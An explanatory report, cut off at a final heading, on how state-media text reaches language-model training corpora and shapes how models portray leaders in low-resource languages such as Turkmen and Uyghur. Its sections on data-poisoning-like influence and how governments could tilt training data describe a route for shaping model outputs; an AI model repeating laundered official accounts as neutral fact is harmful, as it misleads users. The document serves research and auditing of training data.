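# State media in web training data and how language models portray leaders where independent news is scarce

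## How a country's news reaches a language model

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by processing huge quantities of text, most of it copied from the open web. A model's answers about a president or a parliament therefore depend in large part on who has written about them and whether programs can copy that writing for free. In a country with a busy and varied press, many different outlets produce this writing. Elsewhere, the government produces much of it through state media, the news outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. The term is broad. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to the BBC, whose editors are independent of the government, and to RT, which the Russian government controls.

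A model trained on a government's account of its own leaders may repeat that account in an assistant's neutral tone, with no byline to show its source. In *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues call this laundering because readers receive the opinion without learning its origin.

### From a cabinet meeting to an answer

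President Serdar Berdimuhamedov of Turkmenistan held an online cabinet meeting on 12 June 2026. The state news agency, TDH, published its account, *The meeting of the Cabinet of Ministers of Turkmenistan* (2026), the same day. In it, the chairwoman of parliament describes work on the customs and labour codes, and the president, "having heard the information", stresses the importance of further developing new bills. A deputy chairman of the cabinet then describes a planned commission with Slovakia. The agency's site is free to read in Turkmen, Russian and English.

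In the same month, RFE/RL's *Rare Protest Hits Turkmenistan Amid Power Outages* gave a very different picture of the country, reporting that hundreds of people had protested over power cuts during a deepening economic crisis. RFE/RL (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) is an American broadcaster that covers Turkmenistan from abroad. Both articles are on the web, and either could end up in a model's training data.

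News usually enters a language model's training data first through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, had collected over 250 billion pages in 17 years by February 2024, according to Waight and colleagues. Common Crawl releases these pages in batches called snapshots. Whether a snapshot includes a page depends on whether the crawler finds it and the publisher lets the crawler in. Many newspapers now block crawlers or put their articles behind a paywall, but a news agency whose job is to spread the government's message has little reason to do either.

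Raw snapshots are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies, so developers filter them into web corpora, large collections of cleaned pages for training models. The two that matter most here are CulturaX and FineWeb-2. CulturaX combines and cleans earlier collections built on Common Crawl, and holds 6.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 167 languages. FineWeb-2 holds more than 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script, from crawls between mid-2013 and mid-2024. Its sister corpus, FineWeb, covers English up to mid-2025. A page from June 2026 can enter only later releases of these corpora.

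The filters test for language, quality and duplication, but not for editorial independence. An official communiqué is grammatical and tidy, so it should pass them more easily than a hurried blog post. FineWeb's makers deleted copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stays at one address for years can be counted several times. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media pages from the two FineWeb corpora. Removing the copies that recur across snapshots would reduce that number to 58 million.

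The next step is pretraining, the first stage of making a model. The training program runs the corpus through the model, which predicts each next token, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The weights hold something like a set of tendencies about which words follow which, with no list of sources. One cabinet report barely changes them, but thousands of reports that attach the same phrases to the same name can change them a good deal. In post-training, the later stage, developers shape how the model behaves as an assistant, including how it follows instructions, what it declines to do, and how it handles politics. The makers of commercial models do not disclose the full contents of their corpora, so outsiders can rarely confirm that a given page was included.

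When a user asks the finished model in Turkmen what kind of president Berdimuhamedov is, the Turkmen pages should count for more than if the question were in English, because models tend to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question. Whether the answer resembles TDH's account or RFE/RL's depends on how much of each kind of text the model was trained on, how post-training changed the model, and how much it carries over from other languages.

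News can also reach a model through retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The cabinet report can then reach the user without the model having been trained on it.

### Who controls an outlet

To sort the pages in a corpus, a researcher needs a label for each outlet. The most widely used set comes from State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank. Its typology page, *The State Media Matrix*, combines three tests to define seven levels. The first is whether direct state support makes up at least half of the outlet's annual budget. The second is whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or appoints most of its board on political grounds. The third, which the project considers the hardest to judge, is whether journalists can make editorial decisions independently.

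| Level | State pays half the budget or more | State owns it or picks its board | State controls coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captured Private | Dependence on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent State Funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent State Managed | No | Yes | No |
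| Independent Public | No | No | No |

*Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) classifies Kazakhstan's Qazcontent, at one end of the table, as State Controlled because government officials appoint its board, nearly all its money comes from the state, and its coverage spreads official policy. At the other end, South Korea's KBS regained the Independent Public label in 2025, after reforms to the broadcasting laws strengthened its editorial safeguards. Li and colleagues group the top three rows as controlled outlets, whose editorial line the government controls, and the other four as independent outlets, which are state media whose editorial line the government does not control. Most of the evidence relies on these two terms.

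The newest edition, Dragomir's *Independent by Exception* (2026), maps 588 outlets in 168 jurisdictions and finds 83.8 per cent of them controlled. Only 18 are Independent Public. The finer labels can change between editions. China's Xinhua moved from State Controlled to Captured Public because Dragomir had better evidence about its funding, though political control over it stayed as direct as before. Two Indonesian broadcasters, TVRI and RRI, rose to an independent level in 2025 and fell back to State Controlled a year later. Xinhua's change does not affect the two-way split between controlled and independent outlets, but the Indonesian changes do, so applying this year's labels to pages from 2015 will mislabel some of them.

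The labels describe who controls an outlet, not how accurate it is. RFE/RL's parent agency has been labeled State Controlled since 2025, when the Trump administration took direct charge of it, so the report on the Turkmen protest now comes from an outlet with the same label as Qazcontent. But an outlet controlled by the US government is unlikely to flatter the president of Turkmenistan. The label therefore helps explain how a model portrays a leader only if we also know which government controls the outlet.

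Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, has published the World Press Freedom Index every year since 2002. The organisation is concerned with whether journalists can select, produce and disseminate news, according to DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises* (2026). Each country gets a score and falls into one of five bands: good, satisfactory, problematic, difficult or very serious. In the 2026 edition, 52.2 per cent of countries are in the bottom two bands, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Reporters without borders*. Modern Ghana's *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years, warns Reporters Without Borders* reports that Eritrea came last for the third year running and has no independent outlets.

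Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor's labels because they needed to mark individual pages, and a country's score doesn't show who wrote a page. Waight and colleagues used the index because they wanted to compare 37 countries, and a label on an outlet doesn't show that a private newspaper closed ten years ago.

### Adding text and removing it

A government can tilt the written record by adding to it, and official text has some advantages unrelated to its quality. State outlets have not faced the financial pressure that weakened newspapers in democracies, and Waight and colleagues suggest this may be why they often leave their articles outside a paywall. They also publish a great deal, repeat themselves, and are repeated by other outlets. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that run in commercial newspapers as well as party ones. Such text is state-coordinated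 media, meaning news text that a government scripted or selected, wherever it was published. Labeling text by outlet will therefore miss some of it.

The other way is to remove text or stop people from writing it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three forms of censorship, which *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises as fear, friction and flooding. Flooding adds pro-government text. Fear keeps writers quiet because they know the penalty. Friction makes information harder to reach, and people may not notice it. Governments can also take over the outlets that remain, as Iran's did in 2025 with ISNA, which Dragomir and Jasin describe as the country's last semi-independent outlet. Decisions made abroad can also reduce the supply of news. The American funding freezes of 2025 left most of the broadcasters under RFE/RL's parent agency dormant, and some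 of those broadcasters report in languages that few other newsrooms outside a government's reach use.

In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) were early to connect censorship and propaganda with AI. They argued that both make a country's text more uniform, and that this text can then influence AI that companies build in democracies. They also argued that data from democracies can improve the AI that authoritarian states use for repression. Their essay included a research agenda, and much of the measurement came later in the *Nature* paper, which they both co-authored.

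Researchers trying to repair a corpus can count the pages that state media added, trace their phrases, and reduce their share. Missing text is harder to fix because there is nothing to count, and deleting every state media page would not recover reports that journalists were too frightened to file.

Neither requires any intent to influence AI. The officials who approve a cabinet report are thinking of their citizens, their superiors and perhaps foreign embassies, and governments were approving such reports long before language models existed. Waight and colleagues liken the mechanism to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data to change how a model behaves, except that here nobody has to intend the effect. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written for the political science site Good Authority, the same team says it has no evidence that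 governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but expects them to try in future if they have not already started.

### Where the influence should be strongest

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when three conditions hold. First, the institution produces enough of a particular kind of content to affect training. Second, it phrases its key ideas consistently, so the same word sequences recur and the model learns them easily. Third, the language is both scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country, so few other texts, and few writers abroad, offer an alternative.

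This is a hypothesis, and their evidence supports the last condition most directly. That condition concerns language exclusivity, the share of a language's speakers who live in one country, which indicates how far one government can shape the text in that language. When comparing countries, the researchers kept only languages with at least 70 per cent of speakers in a single country, and found that models answered more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Their results on official vaccine schedules also suggested that exclusivity matters beyond government news. Most of their detailed work is on Chinese, which is highly exclusive but hardly scarce, since there is a vast amount of Chinese writing besides the official kind.

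A low-resource language has little digital text available for training models, however many people speak it. Such a language can meet all three conditions at once. Critical mass depends on how much other text there is in the language. An agency that puts out a few reports a day would supply a negligible share of the English text, but in Turkmen, where state media supply 8.3 per cent of the pages in FineWeb-2, a small number of reports can make a difference. Phrasing is also easy to keep consistent when there are few newsrooms and all of them wait for the same official text. Turkmen passes the 70 per cent test too, so most of the people who might write something different in it live under the government they would be writing about.

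A language's small share of web text does not produce this result on its own. Hausa has a similar share, but nearly all of it comes from independent outlets. Scarcity also may not always help a government. Models trained mostly on English appear to use it internally as an intermediate step when processing other languages, so a model trained on very little Turkmen may answer a Turkmen question largely from what it learned in English, including from RFE/RL's reporting. Only tests on the models can show how far this offsets the official text.

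### What someone checking a model has to find out

Anyone trying to find out whether a model repeats the official portrait of a country's leaders, and to address it, first needs to know what is in the training corpus. This includes how much of the text in the country's language comes from state media, which government controls the outlets, and how far official wording has spread to other sites.

An event that no independent reporter covered may leave a data void, a subject with few or no reliable sources, where whoever publishes dominates the search results. Counting the pages in the corpus will not reveal these voids, so researchers need a list of events from outside the corpus to find them.

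Researchers usually study a model's answers with a paired-language audit, in which they ask the model the same question in two languages. They then compare the answers for favourability, or how positively each one presents a leader, institution or government. Because an audit can produce thousands of pairs of answers, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that decides which answer in each pair is more favourable.

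An audit can show that a model portrays a leader more favorably in one language than in another without showing why. The gap could also come from post-training, a poor translation of the question, or people's general tendency to write more warmly about their own country. Researchers therefore have to test whether the training text is the cause.

If the problem comes from the training text, a developer can try source weighting, which changes how much each source counts in training by removing, reducing, repeating or labelling its text. Someone who cannot retrain the model can use retrieval to give it other documents to answer from, if such documents exist.

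## Measuring how much of a language's web text comes from state outlets

The broadest count of state media in training text comes from WorldStateMedia, a dataset covering 136 countries and 114 languages. Li and colleagues extracted its 118 million pages from the two FineWeb corpora. They identified the articles by web address alone, which made it practical to search billions of pages and lets anyone repeat the search for a single language. Relying on addresses also causes most of the method's errors.

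### From a list of outlets to a count of pages

State Media Monitor lists organisations and what they own, such as a news agency with its television channel and two newspapers. Li and colleagues needed a website for every item on the list, because a corpus stores each page with the address where the crawler found it. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to fill in the addresses for each company's entry, then checked them by hand and searched for replacements for the wrong ones. The final list had 640 outlets, which between them own 1,910 channels, stations and titles, at 1,183 distinct addresses in 173 countries.

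Next they searched all of both corpora and copied each page whose domain matched one on the list. They wanted to know what had reached the corpora that developers use, so they did not crawl the outlets' own sites, though that might have turned up more articles. They kept only countries with more than 10,000 matched pages, which cut the number of countries from 171 to 136, and only languages with more than 100,000 pages from any source. They then gave each page its outlet's 2025 label.

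English accounts for 79 million of the articles, but state media make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the pages in each English crawl. State media have large shares only in other languages, which account for 39 million articles. When Li and colleagues removed repeated crawls by keeping one copy per address, the English total fell to 21 million, but the total for other languages fell only to 37 million.

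### What the percentages amount to

For each language, Li and colleagues give the share of FineWeb-2 pages that come from state media, and the share of those that come from controlled outlets. Multiplying the two gives the share of all the language's pages that come from controlled outlets. For Uyghur, 17.8 per cent times 58.5 per cent is 10.4 per cent. For Hausa, 7.0 per cent times 2.7 per cent is 0.2 per cent. The last three columns of the table below give the same product for each group of outlets, and all percentages in the table are shares of all pages in the language.

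| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | All state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets | Outlets with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 0.2% | 6.8% | 0% |
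| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 6.5% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

State media make up the same share of web text in Latin-script Serbian and in Hausa. State-controlled outlets supply nearly all of that share in Serbian but almost none in Hausa, where it comes from foreign public broadcasters. Serbia's state outlets publish in Serbian for readers at home, while Nigeria's publish online almost entirely in English. Li and colleagues found 282,000 English pages from Nigerian state outlets and 323 in all other languages combined.

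Russian and Chinese have low shares of state media pages because so much other text exists in those languages. One per cent of the Russian pages is about 7 million, more than 200 times the 29,500 state media pages in Uyghur. The Chinese figure also leaves out official text that other sites have copied. Waight and colleagues matched wording instead of web addresses and found state-coordinated text in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

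In small languages, a single website can greatly change the measured share. In Uyghur, 10,000 pages account for six percentage points, so a share of 17.8 per cent may reflect a few sites that the crawler happened to cover well.

### Which outlets supply the pages

Li and colleagues give state-media totals by language and by country, but they don't break down each language's total by outlet. Comparing the two sets of totals narrows down which outlets a language's state-media pages come from, and Māori, an easy case, suggests that the comparison works. State media supply 6.8 per cent of 167,000 Māori pages, or about 11,400, and New Zealand's state outlets have 11,400 pages outside English. The results below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

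**Hausa.** State outlets supply about 40,000 pages. Some 39,000 of these come from outlets labelled independent, and at most 323 come from Nigeria's own state outlets. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle, both labelled independent, among the publishers of Hausa news. The BBC cannot account for all 39,000 pages, because British outlets have 81,300 pages outside English and more than half of those are in Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. Deutsche Welle probably supplies a good part of the rest. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) describes a small Hausa corpus with 200,220 tokens from Deutsche Welle and 44,048 from the BBC. The largest source in that corpus is Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, with 343,160 tokens.

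**Amharic.** Of about 28,000 state media pages, 56 per cent come from independent outlets, again most likely the BBC and Deutsche Welle, which both publish in Amharic. The other 12,000 or so could all be Ethiopian, since Ethiopia's state outlets have 17,000 pages in languages other than English. But some may come from the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), which also publishes in Amharic and is labelled controlled in this dataset.

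In Belarusian, 38.5 per cent of the state media pages, about 63,000, come from outlets with no label. Every page from Belarus's own outlets has a label, so these pages must come from abroad. Poland is the only country whose outlets could account for them. Those outlets have about 117,000 unlabelled pages in languages other than English, of which at most about 20,000 can be in Polish. The obvious candidate is Belsat, a television channel that Poland funds to broadcast to Belarus in Belarusian. If the pages are Belsat's, more than a third of the state media text in Belarusian comes from an outlet set up to contradict the Belarusian government.

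**Turkmen.** State outlets supply nearly 20,000 pages in Turkmen, or 8.3 per cent of all pages in the language. Turkmenistan's own outlets have only about 9,000 pages outside English, and some of those will be in Russian, so they supply at most 4 per cent of all Turkmen pages. That is still a large share for one government, but more than half of the state media text in Turkmen comes from other governments' outlets.

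The 17,000 or so controlled Uyghur pages could come from Chinese state outlets, from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster with a Uyghur service, or from both. Another 12,000 Uyghur pages have no label, so they come from somewhere other than Chinese and American outlets, which all have labels. Kazakhstan seems the most likely source, because its outlets have about 172,000 unlabelled non-English pages and only a third of them are in Kazakh.

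Some of the text labelled Uyghur may be in another language. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MC²*, checked by hand the 654 websites behind CulturaX's Uyghur text and found that 16 per cent of the data was Kazakh or Arabic, which use similar scripts. In OSCAR, one of the older collections that CulturaX draws on, the figure was 33 per cent. Kazakhs in China write in Arabic script, so a Kazakh outlet's edition for them could easily be mislabelled as Uyghur. This is a guess about FineWeb-2, which uses its own process for detecting languages. Anyone can test it by grouping the Uyghur articles in WorldStateMedia by outlet, because each article comes with its address and the name of the outlet.

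Li and colleagues note that some outlets lack a label but don't explain why. Their list has 640 outlets, while Dragomir and Jasin surveyed 606 for the 2025 edition of State Media Monitor, so at least 34 probably had no 2025 label to inherit. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Eurasia* (2026) marks entries that the project did not map in a given year, which would leave the same kind of gap. The gaps can be large, with about 90 per cent of Cambodia's 1.09 million English pages unlabelled. Someone working on one country should look up unlabelled outlets by hand rather than count them as independent by default.

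### Labels that change

The biggest labelling dispute is over RFE/RL's parent, the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which also runs VOA and funds Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor classed the agency as independent until 2025, when it changed the label to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 label to pages of every date, which alone moved about 9 million of the 15.7 million American pages in English (58 per cent) from independent to controlled.

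In other languages, every page FineWeb-2 took from these broadcasters predates the change, because the dataset stops in mid-2024. Radio Free Asia often reports on detentions and the repression of ethnic groups in Xinjiang, and the Chinese government rejects those allegations, according to Fortune (2025). After the relabelling, a Uyghur report on the detentions and a Chinese outlet's denial would both count as controlled.

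State Media Monitor has since narrowed what the label covers. Its current profile, *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, updated October 2026), applies it only to VOA and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, which the agency runs directly. Radio Free Asia and RFE/RL are separate corporations that depend on its grants, and according to the profile they "require individual assessments". On that reading, Li and colleagues should not have applied the agency's label to them, and the RFE/RL report on the Turkmen protest has no settled label.

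State Media Monitor has also changed its main reasons for the label. In June 2026 it mainly cited the attempt to dismantle the agency, frozen funds and staff sent home. Its October profile puts more weight on reported interference with coverage, citing an NPR report that a manager had urged editors at VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. Such interference would affect what a model learns from the pages much more directly than the problems cited in June.

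Cooper (2025) points out in *Falling silent* that critics were calling these broadcasters a propaganda arm of American foreign policy long before 2025. The Trump White House, by contrast, accused them of "radical propaganda" of the opposite kind.

Poland shows the same error in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues count 95 per cent of its 2.34 million non-English pages as independent, because State Media Monitor upgraded the country's main public outlets in 2025. Dragomir and Jasin attribute the upgrade to the change of government in late 2023 and describe years of political capture before it. Much of the Polish text now counted as independent therefore dates from years when, by their account, the outlets were politically captured.

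Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of label year matters overall by replacing the 2025 labels with those from 2022. Between 2013 and 2025, the controlled share of English state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent with the 2022 labels, and from 39 to 93 per cent with the 2025 labels. The overall trend holds, but the test is weak evidence about any particular language, where one outlet can decide the result. Matching each page to its own year's label would be better, and Li and colleagues plan to do this. However, State Media Monitor began in 2021, so for older pages a researcher would have to judge the outlet's independence at the time. Labels also keep changing. For example, the 2026 edition moved Spain's national broadcaster, RTVE, up to the independent group, according to State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database*.

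### Sites that the list leaves out

Matching by web address finds only outlets that have a website, and only at listed addresses. Li and colleagues note that countries whose state media is mostly radio and television, such as India, are underrepresented or absent. Outlets that have changed address since 2013 will be missing from the earlier crawls.

A less obvious gap concerns broadcasters that publish in dozens of languages. Many of the American broadcasters' language services have their own websites, but the paper's sample entries give one address for each broadcaster. So does the sample in *State Run Media*, an earlier list from the same lead author.

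Li and colleagues' figures suggest that they missed some of these sites. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) collected 2.8 million VOA articles in 44 languages, while WorldStateMedia has only 208,000 non-English pages from all American outlets combined. Hausa is the clearest case. VOA is a major publisher of Hausa news and its pages would count as controlled, but controlled outlets account for only about 1,100 Hausa pages. Patchy crawling could explain part of this, but the state media share in such languages is probably still higher than the published figure, with more of it coming from abroad.

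### Share of pages, share of news

The share of all web pages that come from state media is an odd measure of influence over how a model describes a president, because most web pages are shops, forums, recipes and religious texts, and few of them mention a president. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the share of news pages would be a better measure, but they don't calculate it. If a fifth of the Turkmen pages were news, the 8.3 per cent from state media would be about 40 per cent of the news in Turkmen.

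Common Crawl's separate news crawl could serve as the denominator. The *Infini-News Corpus* makes 1.36 billion of its articles searchable, dating from August 2016 to April 2026. But the crawl works poorly for the languages that matter most here. *Infini-News* (2026) plots five low-resource languages with four to six orders of magnitude less text than the largest ones. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a given language, and in others it found none. If the only publisher in a month were a state agency, its share would be 100 per cent.

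A better option may be to label the news within an ordinary corpus. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. A classifier has labeled each document by type of text in 104 of those languages, and news reports are often the most common type. A researcher could match the address list against this corpus and divide the number of matching news documents by the total number of news documents. Counting tokens as well as pages would help, because a model learns more from a long speech printed in full than from a three-line notice.

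### What fills the rest

Whatever the denominator, measuring the state share requires knowing what the other 80 or 90 per cent of a language's pages contain. In small languages, much of that text is of poor quality. In the Yiddish part of mC4, another collection that feeds into CulturaX, *MameLoshnLM* (2026) found that at least 29.8 per cent of the documents were machine-translated and another 21.9 per cent were Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish. The translated pages were identified by their web addresses, which marked them as one of many automatic versions of the same site. This method catches only the obvious cases, so the figure for machine translation is a minimum.

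Wikipedia, a possible counterweight to official news, has a milder form of the same problem. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5 per cent) as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, against 13.3 per cent of the 889 articles checked across all languages. The check recognised bots by their user names, so the count is rough. A model can still learn from a translated article, but the account may have been written first in English.

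Religious text makes up an even larger share. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb-2 get more than half their documents from Bible sites or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical sites alone supply more than half. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* notes that most web text in Fongbe, a language of Benin, comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, whose terms prohibit its use for machine learning. The languages in WorldStateMedia are bigger than most of these, so the Bible should matter less there. But where it does fill a corpus, it lowers the state media percentage without adding any information about the government that could compete with the official account of the president.

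Pages filed under the wrong language distort the count more, because one country's state media gets counted as another's. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 single-language corpora from five public collections by hand. They found that at least 15 had no usable text and many were labelled with the wrong language. Newer collections are generally better. When native or fluent speakers inspected samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages, most samples had only a few per cent of documents in the wrong language. Bosnian was the main exception, at 66 to 75 per cent, because the language-identification software had no category for Serbian in Latin script and put most of it under Bosnian.

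FineWeb-2 does have that category, but judging by the numbers in WorldStateMedia, it seems to make much the same mistake. State media supply 4.8 per cent of its 21.2 million Bosnian pages, or about a million, and 93 per cent of that million come from controlled outlets. Bosnia's own state outlets have fewer than 93,000 pages outside English. Serbia's have 991,000, of which only about 250,000 can be labelled as Serbian in either script. Most of the "Bosnian" state media is therefore almost certainly Serbian news, and a developer trying to reduce the Bosnian government's influence on a model's Bosnian by removing these pages would mostly delete articles from Serbian outlets.

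## Finding out what is missing from the record

A researcher cannot tell from a corpus alone which articles are missing from it, so the search has to start with a separate list of the outlets that cover a country and a sample of articles from each. The researcher then checks where each missing article was lost. If the outlet's own site no longer has it, the outlet may have closed. If the site has it but Common Crawl's public index of web addresses does not, the publisher may have blocked the crawler, or the crawler may never have visited. If the index lists the article but the finished corpus lacks it, the filters probably removed it or labeled it as another language.

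### Independent publishers leave the crawls

The longest record of such a loss is in English. Li and colleagues calculated the share of state media pages in each English FineWeb crawl that came from controlled outlets. It rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in mid-2025.

Most of the change over the whole period came from a loss of independent text rather than growth in official text. Based on the rounded percentages, pages from independent outlets fell from roughly 470,000 in the first crawl to 21,000 in the last, while pages from controlled outlets rose from roughly 300,000 to roughly 350,000.

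The share of controlled pages moved in two jumps. In the second half of 2016 it rose from 36 to 60 per cent between two consecutive crawls, because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The crawler probably began to visit more of the state newsrooms' sites, since the newsrooms are unlikely to have doubled their output in a month. Li and colleagues warn that changes in crawler coverage may affect their trends.

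They date the second jump to late 2024 and attribute it to publishers opting out, since independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The rise begins earlier in their crawl-by-crawl figures. Controlled outlets accounted for 70 per cent of state media pages in the last crawl of 2023 and 81 per cent in the first crawl of 2024. Their share then stayed near 80 per cent for most of the year and reached 91 per cent in March 2025.

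The test with the 2022 labels still gave a rise from 33 to 82 per cent, so relabelling does not explain the rise. But the 2025 labels would hide a loss of VOA's pages. They count VOA as controlled in every year, so the controlled share would fall if those pages vanished from the crawls.

Publishers opt out mainly through robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. Obeying it is voluntary, though the large AI companies' crawlers generally do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one of 63 AI-related crawlers, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites.

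Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for the corpora discussed here. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reputable sites barred it, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the misinformation sites. Archived copies of the files show that 23 per cent of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, and nearly 60 per cent did by May 2025. This rise fits the timing of the second jump in English state media.

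Some sites also refuse to send pages to AI crawlers. The two groups were closer on this measure, with 16.9 per cent of reputable sites and 9.8 per cent of misinformation sites refusing both of the Anthropic crawlers in the test.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out that reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more staff and money to manage crawlers. The gap may come from resources more than from attitudes to AI, though the effect on a corpus is the same either way. A bigger limitation here is that they sorted sites by reliability, and a state news agency could fall in either group or neither. Repeating the test on State Media Monitor's list would show directly whether controlled outlets allow crawlers more often than independent ones.

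Paywalls have a similar effect and are harder to detect. A paywalled article can still appear in a corpus as a headline and two sentences, so a count of pages will include it. Comparing a sample of pages in the corpus with the full originals would show which ones were cut short.

### Broadcasters that stopped publishing

In many small languages, foreign broadcasters produce much of the news that the local government does not control. The largest group of these broadcasters shrank abruptly in March 2025, after President Trump ordered cuts at its parent, the U.S. Agency for Global Media. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave, dismissed contractors and suspended Voice of America's broadcasts, according to Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*.

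Save VOA campaigns against the cuts, but much of its case is based on a September 2026 review by the State Department's inspector general. The review found that USAGM carried out most of its cuts in one day and could not show that it had weighed the costs and benefits. *USAGM Agrees To Six Changes After Inspector General Review* (Coats, 2026) also reports that USAGM did not follow key practices. Save VOA adds that USAGM's plan for 2026 gave no reason for the number of languages it kept. So there is no sign that anyone checked which languages would lose their main source of outside news.

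In November 2026, VOA was still working in only eight languages and reaching at most a dozen countries, down from 49 languages and about 100 countries, according to Keys (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*. The ruling concerned the director's job and did not restart any language service. A month earlier, the government was still paying 420 radio staff not to work, at $1.6 million a week, according to Hong (2026), in *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week*. VOA's main English website resumed on 5 October, after nearly 19 months, with translated stories from the surviving services.

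The effect differs by language:

- **Hausa and Amharic.** In July 2026 senators asked the nominee to lead the agency whether she would resume VOA's programmes for Africa, so those services were evidently still silent. The BBC and Deutsche Welle continue to publish in both languages.
- **Uyghur and Khmer.** These depend heavily on Radio Free Asia, which survived with much smaller teams.
- **Pashto.** VOA kept it among the few languages it still used in 2025, and RFE/RL also covers Afghanistan.

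Radio Free Asia (2026) reported in September that its language teams had worked on contract for a year, mostly making podcasts, short videos and social media posts. It was paying for a limited shortwave service itself because it no longer had access to the agency's transmitters. It is now hiring permanent staff, starting with the Korean and Mandarin desks and then moving to the other languages, which include Uyghur and Khmer.

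A video may serve a listener in Cambodia as well as an article or better, but a text corpus captures almost none of its reporting, because the crawler saves the page around the video and not what the reporter says in it. An outlet that keeps reporting, but only by video, can therefore disappear from training data.

Checking the dates on headlines is a quick way to find gaps in coverage. In September 2026, Radio Free Asia's English page of Uyghur news had an opinion piece from 12 May 2026 at the top and a report from 23 September 2025 directly below it, a gap of more than seven months in a section about one of the most closely controlled regions in the world. The gap is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the organisation stopped covering the region, since its September statement links to a February 2026 report in its Uyghur-language section. English reporting has since resumed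 with Radio Free Asia's *From a cardboard box to an iron cage* (2026), about a Uyghur father pleading for his daughter's release from a Chinese prison.

RFE/RL fared better. Its Belarus service supplied *Beloruski lider ublažava ratnu retoriku nakon ultimatuma Zelenskog*, a June 2026 video on the Belarusian president's softer tone about the war in Ukraine, for Radio Slobodna Evropa, the organisation's Balkan site. Its Balkan service produced another video, *The Rise Of Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, in July.

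FineWeb-2 ends too early to show any of this, and the older snapshots still contain the old articles. A corpus built from later crawls would have Radio Free Asia's detailed Khmer or Uyghur coverage up to early 2025 and much less afterwards, while the state outlets keep publishing. A model trained on it could answer well about an arrest in 2022 but give only the official version of one in 2026.

### What the filters discard

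A page can be online and open to crawlers and still fail to reach the model. Cleaning programs reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or too unlike normal prose, and a rule tuned on English may not work well for a language with longer words or different punctuation. FineWeb-2 adapted its filters to each language for this reason. Mistaken language labels also remove text. For example, a Uyghur article labeled as Kazakh will be missing from the Uyghur corpus.

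Measurement has its own cut-off. Because Li and colleagues dropped the smallest languages, nobody can read from their tables whether state text dominates those.

To test the filters, a researcher can take a few hundred articles each from a known independent outlet and a state agency, find them in Common Crawl's raw snapshots, and compare how many from each source remain in the finished corpus. If 80 per cent of the agency's articles remain and 40 per cent of the independent outlet's do, the filters have changed the political balance of the corpus without any rule about politics. Someone who reads the language should look through the rejected pages, because the filters will have been right to remove some of them.

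### Encyclopedias behind a wall

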